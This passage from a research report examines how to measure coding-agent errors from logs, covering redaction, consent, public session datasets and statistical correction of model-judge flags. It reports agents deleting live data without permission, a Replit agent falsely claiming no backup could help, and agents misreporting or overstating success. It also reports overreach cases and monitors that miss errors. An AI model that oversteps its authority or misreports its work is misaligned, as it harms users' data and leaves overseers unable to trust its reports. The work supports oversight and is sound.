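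The database's own log may not show whether a person or an agent deleted the data. In an ordinary session, Claude Code runs under the account of the developer who started it, not a service account of its own. If it uses that developer's password, the database's log will list the deletion under the developer's name. The logged command may not identify the database either, because developers often keep the database's address in a variable, and the log then contains the variable's name but not its value. A command meant for a test copy can therefore reach live data and look the same in the log.

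Damage discovered late is the most likely to have no surviving log. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a business owner who discovers missing orders at the end of the quarter may have no transcript left to examine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83 percent involved users who noticed at once, 10 percent users who noticed later, and 8 percent users who had not noticed at all. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people mostly report damage they have seen.

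### Why requests are hard to join into sessions

Model providers also have trouble connecting the requests that belong to a single agent run. Each time a customer's agent needs to choose its next step, it sends the conversation so far to the provider's API. The provider returns an answer, and the customer's software carries out any tool call. The next request may arrive a second or an hour later. Anthropic can connect these requests for its own product, Claude Code, but not reliably for customers' agents.

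For a simple agent, a provider could match requests from the same run by their text, because each request repeats the conversation so far and adds to it. This method fails when the agent replaces a long conversation with a summary or starts several helpers with their own instructions. Separate runs would also be hard to tell apart if a company started hundreds from the same template, because their first requests would be nearly identical.

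If a single request includes the owner's instruction to ask first and the agent then calls for the deletion, the log still shows that the agent disobeyed. But the request contains only what happened before it was sent. The database's reply, the owner's protest, the restored backup and the agent's final message can appear only in later requests, if at all.

Suppose the shop's agent came from a startup that builds on Claude, and the database runs at a cloud host. Anthropic has the requests to Claude, the startup has the session and the approvals, and the host has the database's log and any backups. The shop's owner knows what she wanted. None of them could calculate a rate of damaging deletions from their own records.

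A shared identifier could connect some of these records. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it attaches a trace identifier to every model request. It also passes one to the shell commands it runs, so a database program that reads the identifier could add records of its own operations to the same trace. Few of these links exist automatically, because the program has to support the identifier and needs its own export settings, and Claude Code doesn't send the identifier to other companies that host the model.

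### Recording effects instead of commands

It is hard to tell from a command alone what state the data was in before and after it ran. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete a file with `rm`, with an option of `find`, or with a line of Python. Searching the logs for `rm` would miss the other two. A routine build command can also run a hidden script that rewrites the user's settings, and neither the agent nor the user could tell this from the text of the command.

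They therefore built YoloFS, which records effects in the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. The agent's changes go into a staging area, where the agent can keep working with the changed files while the originals stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

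YoloFS also writes a journal, which records what was there before an agent stages, deletes or renames a file or folder. The journal also records attempts that YoloFS blocked or asked the user about, the user's answers, and changes to the access rules. For files, this covers several facts missing from an ordinary trace, including the location, the earlier contents and some approvals. The staging area also serves as a backup.

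Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other one. With YoloFS, it saw the list of changes and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code and the researchers designed the harmful commands themselves, so these results are weak evidence of how often agents would catch such damage in real work.

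When an agent undoes a mistake, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its journal, so an investigator could count errors that left no trace in the final files. But YoloFS clears the journal if the user discards the whole session, which users are most likely to do when the agent has done serious damage. Anyone counting errors would have to save a copy before then. The journal also doesn't record file reads that an existing rule already allowed, so it could miss a leaked password.

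More importantly, YoloFS covers only files on one Linux machine. Some small databases are single files, and YoloFS would preserve their earlier versions. But most live business databases run on other servers, where YoloFS can't record deletions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer similar staging, which would help more with cases like Replit's.

### Which errors the logs can reveal

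Logs that follow current standards are enough to detect most misreports, such as a false "all tests pass", if the content fields are turned on. They may not be enough to check claims about the world outside the session. For example, the Replit agent falsely stated that no backup could help, but unless the agent had tried the rollback, a trace would not have proved the statement false.

Searching logs for apologies would be a poor way to find harmful errors. In the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, only 21 percent of agents recognized the harm and apologized, while 68 percent carried on as if nothing had happened and 11 percent gave a false account. The share that apologizes could be quite different in sessions that nobody reported.

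Agent logs provide only part of the evidence needed to identify errors of authority. A full transcript contains any limit that the user set in the conversation, such as a code freeze. Investigators need the original transcript, not the shortened version that the agent was working from late in a session. In 28 of the 290 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text when the software condensed a long conversation. Claude Code logs each time it condenses a conversation, so an investigator could check whether the agent still had an instruction when it violated it. Limits that exist only in a company's policies or in someone's head are not in the transcript, and the OpenTelemetry conventions do not yet provide a standard way to record them.

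The standards fall short on destroyed and exposed data. Agent logs can record destructive commands, and sometimes the number of rows or files affected, but confirming a loss requires records from the database or its host. Exposure is harder to confirm, because the log may record that the agent sent a file but not who opened it. Researchers should label counts from agent logs alone as counts of attempts.

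### Public collections of real sessions

Companies rarely publish their logs, so outside researchers rely on developers who make their own sessions public. The two main sources are SpecStory and SWE-chat.

SpecStory saves chats with coding agents as text files in the project's folder, so the chats can become public if the developer publishes the project on GitHub. Tang and colleagues searched GitHub for these files in April 2026 and collected 14,789 sessions from 1,441 projects, going back to September 2024. SpecStory exports don't record which model the agent used, and more than 9,000 of these sessions don't name the agent either. Some also omit tool calls. The missing tool calls matter most for misreports, because nobody can check an agent's statement about a test without the test's result.

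*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the trace. It collects sessions from public projects whose developers use Entire, a tool that stores each session's log alongside the code it produced. Because developers use Entire to keep a searchable history of their projects, not to report failures, the collection is far better than news reports for estimating error rates. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The researchers remove personal information and passwords before releasing the data.

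Both collections are small next to what a tool's maker can see. Anthropic's analysis of coding expertise drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, while SWE-chat has roughly 12,000 from that product. Smaller public pools also exist. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions, credits three other sources of donated logs: DataClaw, Pi and Hyperswitch. SyFI TraceLab, at the University of Washington, offers 665,453 agent steps (calls to the model) from Claude and Codex. Combining such pools takes care because they may define a session differently. TraceLab counts one continuous stretch of work as a session, even if it covers several problems, whereas Claude Code starts a new session number whenever the user clears the conversation.

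Between SWE-chat's April and September releases, Claude Code's share fell from 85 to 69 percent, and the average number of tool calls per session rose from about 59 to about 111. If the error rate per call had stayed the same, the number of errors per session would have almost doubled. About 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own project, so the habits of one company's developers strongly influence the data.

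SWE-chat contains no private business code, and few public hobby projects are likely to be connected to a customer database. Agents in this collection probably have fewer chances to do expensive damage than agents used inside companies. A low rate of destroyed data in SWE-chat would therefore be weak evidence that the rate is also low at a company such as a bank.

The logs also leave out abandoned work, because Entire never publishes a log if the developer throws away everything the agent did. In Baumann and colleagues' study, a model rated the success of sessions from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They estimated that the average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10 percent of the true total and all deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30 percent. Nobody knows the real share, and developers would be especially likely to abandon a session in which the agent wrecked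 the project.

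## Secrets, private code and customer data in agent logs

The logging settings that record enough content to reveal an agent's errors also record passwords, unpublished code and customers' personal details. Anyone measuring errors has to decide how much of this material to keep and who may read it. This choice affects the results because some common ways of cleaning a log remove evidence of errors, while still leaving customers identifiable.

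### How sensitive material enters a trace

Agent software usually stores the result of each tool call word for word in a session file. If the agent opens a settings file to find out why an app can't reach its database, the session file then contains the database password. A command that prints environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, can add every access key on the machine. A query on a customer table returns names and addresses. A computer-use agent's screenshot captures whatever else is on the screen, such as an open inbox.

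Secrets may end up in a log without the user typing or noticing them. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an audit of agent session logs that found the key to a paid AI service. A debugging command had printed the full command line of a running experiment, which included the key. A scanner that looks for simple lines such as "api_key = ..." would have missed it.

Add-ons create more leaks of this kind. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that prepare an agent for a particular job, and found security problems in 520 of them. Leftover debugging lines that print values to the screen made up 73.5 percent of the vulnerability patterns. Agent software captures printed text and gives it to the model, so a printed password that would do little harm on a developer's own screen becomes part of the conversation.

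### Counts of leaked secrets

The clearest counts come from files that developers published by accident. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, a blog post by the security company Lakera, explains that Claude Code saves approved commands in a settings file inside the project folder. If a command includes a password, a developer who publishes the folder may publish the password too. Lakera scanned new and updated packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the scan found the settings file in 428 of about 46,500 packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials.

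Public session logs also contain secrets in text that users cannot read. Model providers return a model's hidden reasoning as encrypted text, which the agent's software keeps and sends back with later requests. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) exploited a weakness in this process to recover the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks from public repositories. They found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information. Of these, 62 API keys (credentials that programs use to access a service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from genuine user sessions. Some users had cleaned the readable part of their logs before publishing them.

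Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports a much larger count, 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Ayrey's company makes the scanner. Most of the credentials came from collections of code and web pages, and the paper covers chat logs only in passing. In one case, a key that somebody pasted into a ChatGPT conversation entered WildChat, a public collection of chats, and spread from there to 1,131 datasets. Leaked customer data, such as a home address, can't be cancelled the way a key can.

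None of these counts gives a rate per session. Panfilov and colleagues' figures work out to about one credential per 1,700 reasoning blocks, but a session can include many blocks, and the figures exclude tool results, where secrets seem most likely to appear. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leakage under realistic development conditions. Private logs may well contain more secrets than public ones, since GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal code repositories are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded passwords.

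### One trace under three kinds of redaction

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the agent to delete a test account's orders. The agent saves a temporary list of orders, deletes a real customer's orders by mistake, removes the list and reports success. The table shows this invented trace in full and after three kinds of cleaning.

| Event | Full trace | Content left out | Generic placeholders | Consistent tokens |
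|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Delete orders of test@shop.example | Length only | Delete orders of [EMAIL] | Delete orders of [EMAIL-1] |
| A new file | Saves /tmp/list.csv | Write tool, success | Saves [PATH] | Saves [PATH-1] |
| A database command | Deletes orders of tess@mail.example | Shell tool, success | Deletes orders of [EMAIL] | Deletes orders of [EMAIL-2] |
| The database's reply | 37 rows deleted | 15 bytes returned | 37 rows deleted | 37 rows deleted |
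| A file deletion | Deletes /tmp/list.csv | Shell tool, success | Deletes [PATH] | Deletes [PATH-1] |
| The final message | Claims to have deleted orders of test@shop.example | Length only | Claims to have deleted orders of [EMAIL] | Claims to have deleted orders of [EMAIL-1] |

Without the content, the two deletions look identical in the log. An investigator will wrongly count the temporary list as damage if they treat every deletion as suspicious, and will miss the lost orders if they ignore deletions.

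Generic placeholders are worse in one respect, because they make the serious error look like correct work. The request, the command and the final message all contain [EMAIL], so the agent seems to have done what the owner asked and reported it truthfully. The harmless deletion still looks alarming, since [PATH] could stand for the folder with the shop's backups.

Consistent tokens solve both problems. They show that the agent deleted the orders of [EMAIL-2] when the owner had named [EMAIL-1], and that the file it removed was one it had just created. But an investigator still can't tell whether [EMAIL-2] is a paying customer or a second test account, which greatly affects how severe the error was.

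### What redaction costs, and what it protects

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured this trade-off on 240 runs of simple data workflows with synthetic customers. They planted faults, such as output with the wrong customer's records, in 210 of the runs, and 190 of those runs produced a wrong result. They then gave cleaned copies of the traces to a diagnostic program, applied its proposed repairs and checked the new output. They also searched each copy for the customer's full email address or account number, including encoded forms.

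| Version of the trace | Wrong results repaired, of 190 | Customer's identifier found, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 190 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 120 | 163 |
| Sensitive fields deleted | 120 | 226 |
| Presidio, default settings | 164 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 95 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 190 | 0 |
| Consistent tokens | 190 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction replaces text that matches a known format, such as an email address. In this test, it hid all 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's records, yet the customer's identifier remained in about two-thirds of the runs, partly because notifications contained the address in an encoded form. Presidio, a widely used redaction tool that can recognize names with a trained model, preserved more of the evidence, largely because it left more identifiers in place.

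Comparison facts are statements that the data holder works out before releasing the trace, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". They reveal little, but the data holder has to guess which comparisons an investigator will need. Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written program on 42 other faulty runs. It got 39 right with comparison facts and all 42 with consistent tokens.

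The zeros in the last column are probably too optimistic, because the researchers designed their tokens for the same kinds of identifier that their search looked for. Row counts also exposed customers. In 97 of the 240 runs, anyone who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer, whichever method had cleaned the trace. Deleting the counts stopped this attack, and the first program still repaired every fault. But in a study of destroyed data, a count such as "37 rows deleted" may be the only evidence of how much an agent removed.

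Another choice is how long a token lasts. If a customer or user keeps the same token across sessions, researchers can count repeated errors affecting that person. In Xu and colleagues' test, lasting tokens also let a program perfectly match traces that shared a customer and input. Using new tokens for each run reduced matching to chance in one of three workflows, but much of the matching remained possible in the other two.

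Matching traces also makes it easier to infer users' traits. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models infer the traits of 1,000 synthetic users from their agents' tool calls, without the conversations. The models were right 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when they guessed without any trace. Combining each user's traces from travel, health, shopping and career tasks raised their accuracy to 33 percent. The models almost never recovered highly specific identifiers. Most of the useful clues came from the arguments and results of tool calls, which investigators also need to judge an error.

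Patterns miss some secrets even of the types they target. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 sessions. Replacing secrets with labeled placeholders still left 23.5 percent of the credentials recoverable, because some were split up or buried in longer text. Sensitive material may also have no fixed format to match, as in the file name "layoff_bob.pdf". A small local model raised Xia and Park's detection score for such file names from 0.57 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

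The timing of redaction also matters. Xia and Park redacted the text before the model read it, to keep secrets from the provider. With generic placeholders, the agents succeeded at 2.5 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 89.5 to 100 percent when the substitutes kept the form of the original path or key. A company that puts generic placeholders into the text its agent reads may therefore cause some of the errors it is trying to count. Redacting a copy of the log afterwards avoids this, but the provider will already have received the secrets.

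Some measurements are still possible after logs are heavily cleaned. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for working out which of several agents wrote each passage, and it was almost as accurate after placeholders replaced names and emails. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) found that metadata was enough to detect failed runs almost perfectly, but identified the step where the failure began at most 0.5 percent of the time. Researchers could still count tool calls, rejected actions and crashed runs without seeing any content. They would miss most misreports and most errors of authority, because detecting either depends on comparing pieces of text.

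### Limiting time, access and detail

Restricting access to a log leaves its contents intact, so people with access can measure everything it recorded, but nobody else can check their results.

A short retention period limits how long a secret is at risk in one copy of a session, but there are often several copies. Claude Code and Codex both save session files on the developer's machine, and Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the folders for people who want to share their sessions. The files can include prompts, command output and private code even when the telemetry leaves them out. Claude Code's default 30-day limit applies only to the local transcripts, and Xia and Park note that providers may keep transcripts even if they don't train models on them.

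Deleting logs early mostly affects the count of damage discovered late, because a detector can find many other errors within days. A company could label its sessions for errors before deleting them and keep only the labels, but then nobody could recheck a disputed case or run a better detector on the old sessions.

In aggregate-only analysis, a company publishes totals and withholds individual sessions, often with a minimum group size so that no figure describes just one or two customers. Suppose a company publishes no count below 50, and its agent deleted 12 live databases in a million sessions. The company can still publish the rate of common errors, but not the number of deletions. If it leaves the entry blank, readers can't distinguish 12 deletions from zero, while "fewer than 50" at least shows them that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 sessions. Breaking results down by model or type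 of database makes the problem worse, since even 200 deletions might be split into groups of ten or twenty.

A data holder can also analyze logs entirely inside its own systems. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to label about 400,000 Claude Code transcripts and published only combined results. It checked some labels against automatic telemetry, which showed code changes, for example, in more than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. Telemetry does not record whether an agent's final message was true, so a company that measured misreports this way would need people to read at least some transcripts.

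### Whose consent is at stake

Developers can agree to share their own sessions, but they may do so without realizing what they are sharing. Baumann and colleagues use public projects whose developers turned on session logging and whose licenses allow redistribution. The SpecStory files that Tang and colleagues collected are also public, but a developer may have uploaded a project without thinking about the chats saved in its folder. Even developers who deliberately publish their sessions may not know everything in them, as the credentials in encrypted reasoning show.

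Employers have a separate claim, because a session can contain code the company owns. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer recalled that senior leaders at first discouraged outside AI tools for fear of leaking proprietary information. Another advised engineers to share nothing with AI that would expose client details, security keys or system design specifics. Developers also have an interest in privacy that their employers may not share, since companies can now obtain full transcripts of their staff's Claude Code sessions.

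A customer whose record appears in a query result has the most to lose if the log is shared, but the least say in whether it is. She took no part in the session and probably doesn't know it happened. If she gave a shop her address so that it could deliver a parcel, that is a weak justification for including the address in a research dataset.

A computer-use agent's screenshots record pages that belong to website operators. A page behind a login may also show other members' messages, and the agent's user can't consent for those members or for the operator. Removing screenshots would protect them, but a screenshot may be the only evidence of what the agent could see before it clicked. Images can matter in coding sessions too. In one session collected by Baumann and colleagues, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. Baumann and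 colleagues don't collect images that users attach to prompts, so their data keeps the written complaint in such a case but not the screenshot that proves it.

### How outsiders could study the logs

When developers opt in to publishing their agent logs, anyone can check every label. Baumann and colleagues report that, since April 2026, other researchers have used their SWE-chat collection to build benchmarks, calibrate monitoring systems and measure how often agents overstate their success. But developers can't reliably withdraw what they publish. In *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, Willison (2026) says he is "often paranoid" about revealing a key in published Claude Code transcripts, and he built a scanner that searches for known secrets and their encoded forms. Developers who work with more sensitive data, such as those at a bank, have good reason to publish nothing.

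People can donate selected sessions to a shared collection, such as the nonprofit Trace Commons. Hugging Face recommends a tool for the coding agent Pi that redacts known secrets, checks sessions with a scanner and a model review, and uploads only those that pass. Donated sessions can be very useful as test material, as in *SWE-Together*, but they are a weak basis for estimating error rates. Donors may choose their most interesting sessions, and a filter that rejects sessions containing credentials may also reject those in which an agent misused a credential. A collection would give considerably better estimates if it asked donors for every session from a fixed month and recorded how many they withheld.

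Vetted access lets approved researchers read private logs under contract, ideally on the data holder's own computers. It could cover the commercial work that public collections miss and allow outsiders to check labels by hand. But more people would see customers' records, and a company that chooses the researchers could favor friendly ones.

When the company runs the queries itself, it exposes the least private data and can cover the most sessions. But readers of the published results see only totals and a few examples, and Anthropic paraphrased many of the examples in its Claude Code study from SWE-chat. To see what the company's labels mean in practice, outsiders still depend on developers who publish their sessions.

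The best argument for wider access to agent logs is that a company counting its own agent's errors chooses the definition, the detector and the publication date, and benefits from a low figure. Companies can reasonably object that one leaked archive could expose the keys of thousands of customers, and that removing names wouldn't protect know-how. *RedAct* (2026) describes how raw traces can reveal formulas, thresholds and checking routines that others could reuse. Users may object that even a log without their conversations reveals something about their health or religion.

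These objections are strong reasons not to release commercial logs, but much weaker reasons not to let outsiders design the queries. Outside researchers could write the rules for labeling errors, and the company could use the same model to apply them to its private logs and to the public SWE-chat data. The researchers could then check the SWE-chat labels by hand to see whether the model labels errors accurately, without reading any customer's data. This check would be least reliable for destroyed customer data, because few public projects have a customer database for an agent to delete.

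## Turning flagged sessions into an error rate

Nobody can read millions of agent sessions by hand, so software has to flag the suspicious ones. The number of flagged sessions can differ greatly from the number with errors, because when an error is rare, most flagged sessions are harmless, and the software also misses some real errors. Investigators can still estimate the true error rate if they measure how often the software flags harmless sessions and how often it misses real errors.

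### From raw sessions to flags

Estimating an error rate starts with a written definition of the error. Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent deletes data without permission. The definition has to specify whether to count the deletion of a temporary file the agent created, or a deletion the user reversed a minute later.

If a scoring scheme has no category for an error, the error may be recorded under the wrong one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using conversations generated by a test program. An AI model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, but had no category for a wrong item in the cart or a mishandled order confirmation. Across 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes describing such problems, and 113 of them were recorded under "brand voice".

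Next, the company lists every session from a fixed period, including crashed and abandoned ones, and picks some at random. Flagged sessions can't replace this random sample. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two groups of sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those in which users approved commands by hand and 2.4 percent of those in which an automated check did so. If the software flags one in 1,000 manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions is about 6 harmful sessions per 100,000 manually approved ones. If it flags one in 100, the figure is about 63. Neither figure includes harmful sessions that the software missed. The comparison between the two groups could also change if the software flags one kind of session more readily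 than the other.

A filter that takes little compute can then discard sessions in which the error is very unlikely, such as those with no command that deletes data. A model judge, an AI model that labels errors using a written rubric, reads the remaining traces. Its mistakes add to the filter's. If the filter keeps 90 percent of the real errors and the judge recognizes 89 percent of those, together they catch about 80 percent.

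The judge's accuracy also depends on which parts of the trace it reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a monitor tested on a case where a model had kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Anthropic also removes the agent's messages and the tools' results from what the check that approves Claude Code's commands can read. It found that including them made the check worse at recognizing overreach, but a judge that looks for misreports needs both the messages and the results.

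### Why most flags are false

Suppose the company has 100,000 sessions, and 50 of them, or 0.05 percent, contain the error. The filter and judge together flag 80 percent of the sessions with the error (their sensitivity) and leave 99.5 percent of the sessions without it unflagged (their specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No error | 500 | 99,450 | 99,950 |
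| Total | 540 | 99,460 | 100,000 |

The precision, the share of flagged sessions with a real error, is 40 in 540, or about 7 percent. The judge wrongly flags only one error-free session in 200, but error-free sessions are so common that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than twelve to one.

A company that published the flagged rate of 0.54 percent would overstate its error rate about elevenfold. If the true rate were above about 2.4 percent, the flagged rate would understate it instead, because this judge would miss more errors than it falsely flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold for any judge.

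A specificity of 99.5 percent is realistic for single actions. Anthropic tested its check for Claude Code on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. That specificity is harder to reach for whole sessions, because every call is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge with a 0.4 percent false alarm rate examined 60 calls in each session, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag 21 percent of the error-free sessions.

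Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a set of known errors. Anthropic's check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones a judge is most likely to miss.

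### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backward from the flagged rate. Flags come from two places, the real errors that the judge catches and the error-free sessions that it gets wrong:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that medical researchers use for screening tests:

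true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 0.0054 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.0004, and the denominator is 0.80 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.795. Dividing them gives 0.0005, or 0.05 percent, which is the correct error rate.

If the company believes that the specificity is 99.4 percent, the numerator becomes 0.0054 + 0.994 − 1 = −0.0006, and the estimated error rate is about minus 0.08 percent, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. If the company instead believes that the specificity is 99.6 percent, the estimate is 0.18 percent, three and a half times the true rate. These two results come from specificity values only 0.2 percentage points apart, and the company has to estimate the specificity.

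To estimate it, people label a set of sessions that the judge has also labeled, called a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples. The formula accounts for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the main sample. If people label 10,000 error-free sessions and 50 sessions with errors, the company's estimate is 0.05 percent, plus or minus about 0.18 percentage points. Since a rate can't be negative, the interval runs from zero to 0.23 percent.

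About nine-tenths of the variance behind that interval comes from uncertainty in the specificity. To estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 1.9 million error-free sessions, far more than the company set out to study. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the error-rate estimate would still be uncertain by almost 0.06 points, because the number of false flags varies by chance between samples.

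The correction is much more useful for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge approves 30 percent of answers, and about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, which is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. That range would be too wide to estimate the rate of an error that occurs in one session in 2,000.

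### When the judge's accuracy changes

The correction also fails if the judge's accuracy on the calibration set differs from its accuracy on the sessions the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works on a different mix of sessions as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the work was actually correct, but that condition looks doubtful for agents.

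*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three model judges that graded web agents. The judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third. They marked the other successful runs as failures, so long runs produced far more false flags. A company that calibrates its judge on short sessions and uses it on long ones could therefore report many errors that never happened. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ in other ways.

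In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same sensitivity and specificity. The worst result was off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 attempts.

Comparisons between an old and a new model are especially error-prone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, reusing one model's calibration for the other made the better model look worse, with an interval that appeared conclusive. The same could easily happen with agents. If the company's new model writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 99.5 to 99.4 percent, and the company keeps the old calibration, its estimated error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.18 percent even if the true rate is unchanged.

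Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting a corrected figure. If it is near zero, the judge barely distinguishes good work from bad, and the correction magnifies any mistake in the calibration. But when errors are rare, even a high value doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The company's judge scores 0.795, better than any that Fiedler tested in math or biology, and the corrected estimate still can't rule out a rate of zero.

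### Reading the flagged sessions

The company can get a better estimate with less work by having people read all 540 flagged sessions. The readers will find the 40 real errors and discard every false flag, so the judge's specificity will no longer affect the estimate.

That leaves the 99,460 unflagged sessions, which contain 10 errors that the company doesn't know about. If people read 3,000 of these sessions, chosen at random, they will most likely find no errors, since a sample of that size contains only 0.3 errors on average.

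The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate when, as here, no errors are found. If each session has a probability r of containing an error, the probability of finding none in n independent sessions is (1 − r)^n. That probability falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Here the bound is 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent, which means at most about 99 missed errors among the unflagged sessions.

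The 100,000 sessions therefore contain between 40 and about 139 errors, a rate of 0.04 to 0.14 percent. This interval is narrower than the one from the correction, and its lower end is well above zero, although people had to read only 3,540 sessions instead of more than 10,000. To lower the upper end by cutting the possible missed errors from 99 to 10, people would have to read about 30,000 unflagged sessions. If the company wants a rate for all its sessions, not just this sample, it also has to account for chance variation in the 40 errors found.

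Each session the readers check represents about 33 sessions, so an error found among the 3,000 adds about 33 errors to the estimate. The readers' own mistakes are multiplied in the same way. If they wrongly label one harmless session in 1,000 as an error, they add about 100 false errors to the estimate. A second person should therefore try to refute every error found. In one round of Zhang and colleagues' review, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and only 85 remained after this kind of challenge.

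The company also has to decide in advance how many sessions people will read. Ameur and colleagues simulated investigators who recalculated an ordinary 95 percent interval after every run and could stop whenever they liked. In only 53.5 percent of the simulations did every interval contain the true rate. They describe a method that allows for constant checking, which raised that figure to 99.5 percent but produces wider intervals.

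### What zero errors can show

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes zero failures as the typical result of a 2,000-run safety test of an AI model. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 667. An agent that handles a million sessions a day could fail in about 350 of them and still pass such a test half the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs.

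The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. If people recognize only 80 percent of the errors in the sessions they read, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. A model judge's sensitivity may be so low that zero flags are almost no evidence of a low error rate.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in which the ordering agent's automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, even though people confirmed 23 separate defects in them. By the rule of three, the check's sensitivity to such defects is no more than about 13 percent. The software around the judge failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a few fixed rules, so the judge's notes about defects never affected the outcome. When a detector flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number however many errors there are, so a company can't use it to correct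 the error rate.

### Reading more of the risky sessions

Reading sessions at random wastes most of the effort on ones where little could go wrong. At an error rate of 0.05 percent, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen sessions to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value. If errors were ten times rarer, reviewers would have to read about two million.

Reviewers can instead read a larger share of the risky sessions than of the rest and correct for it afterward. Suppose a filter sorts the 100,000 sessions into 10,000 risky ones, which contain 45 of the 50 errors, and 90,000 ordinary ones, which contain the other 5. Suppose also that reviewers have time to read 2,000 sessions. Each error they find counts for the number of sessions it represents, so if they read 1,000 of the 10,000 risky sessions, an error there counts for 10. The last column of the table gives the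 standard deviation, which measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true total of 50.

| Sessions read | Errors found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
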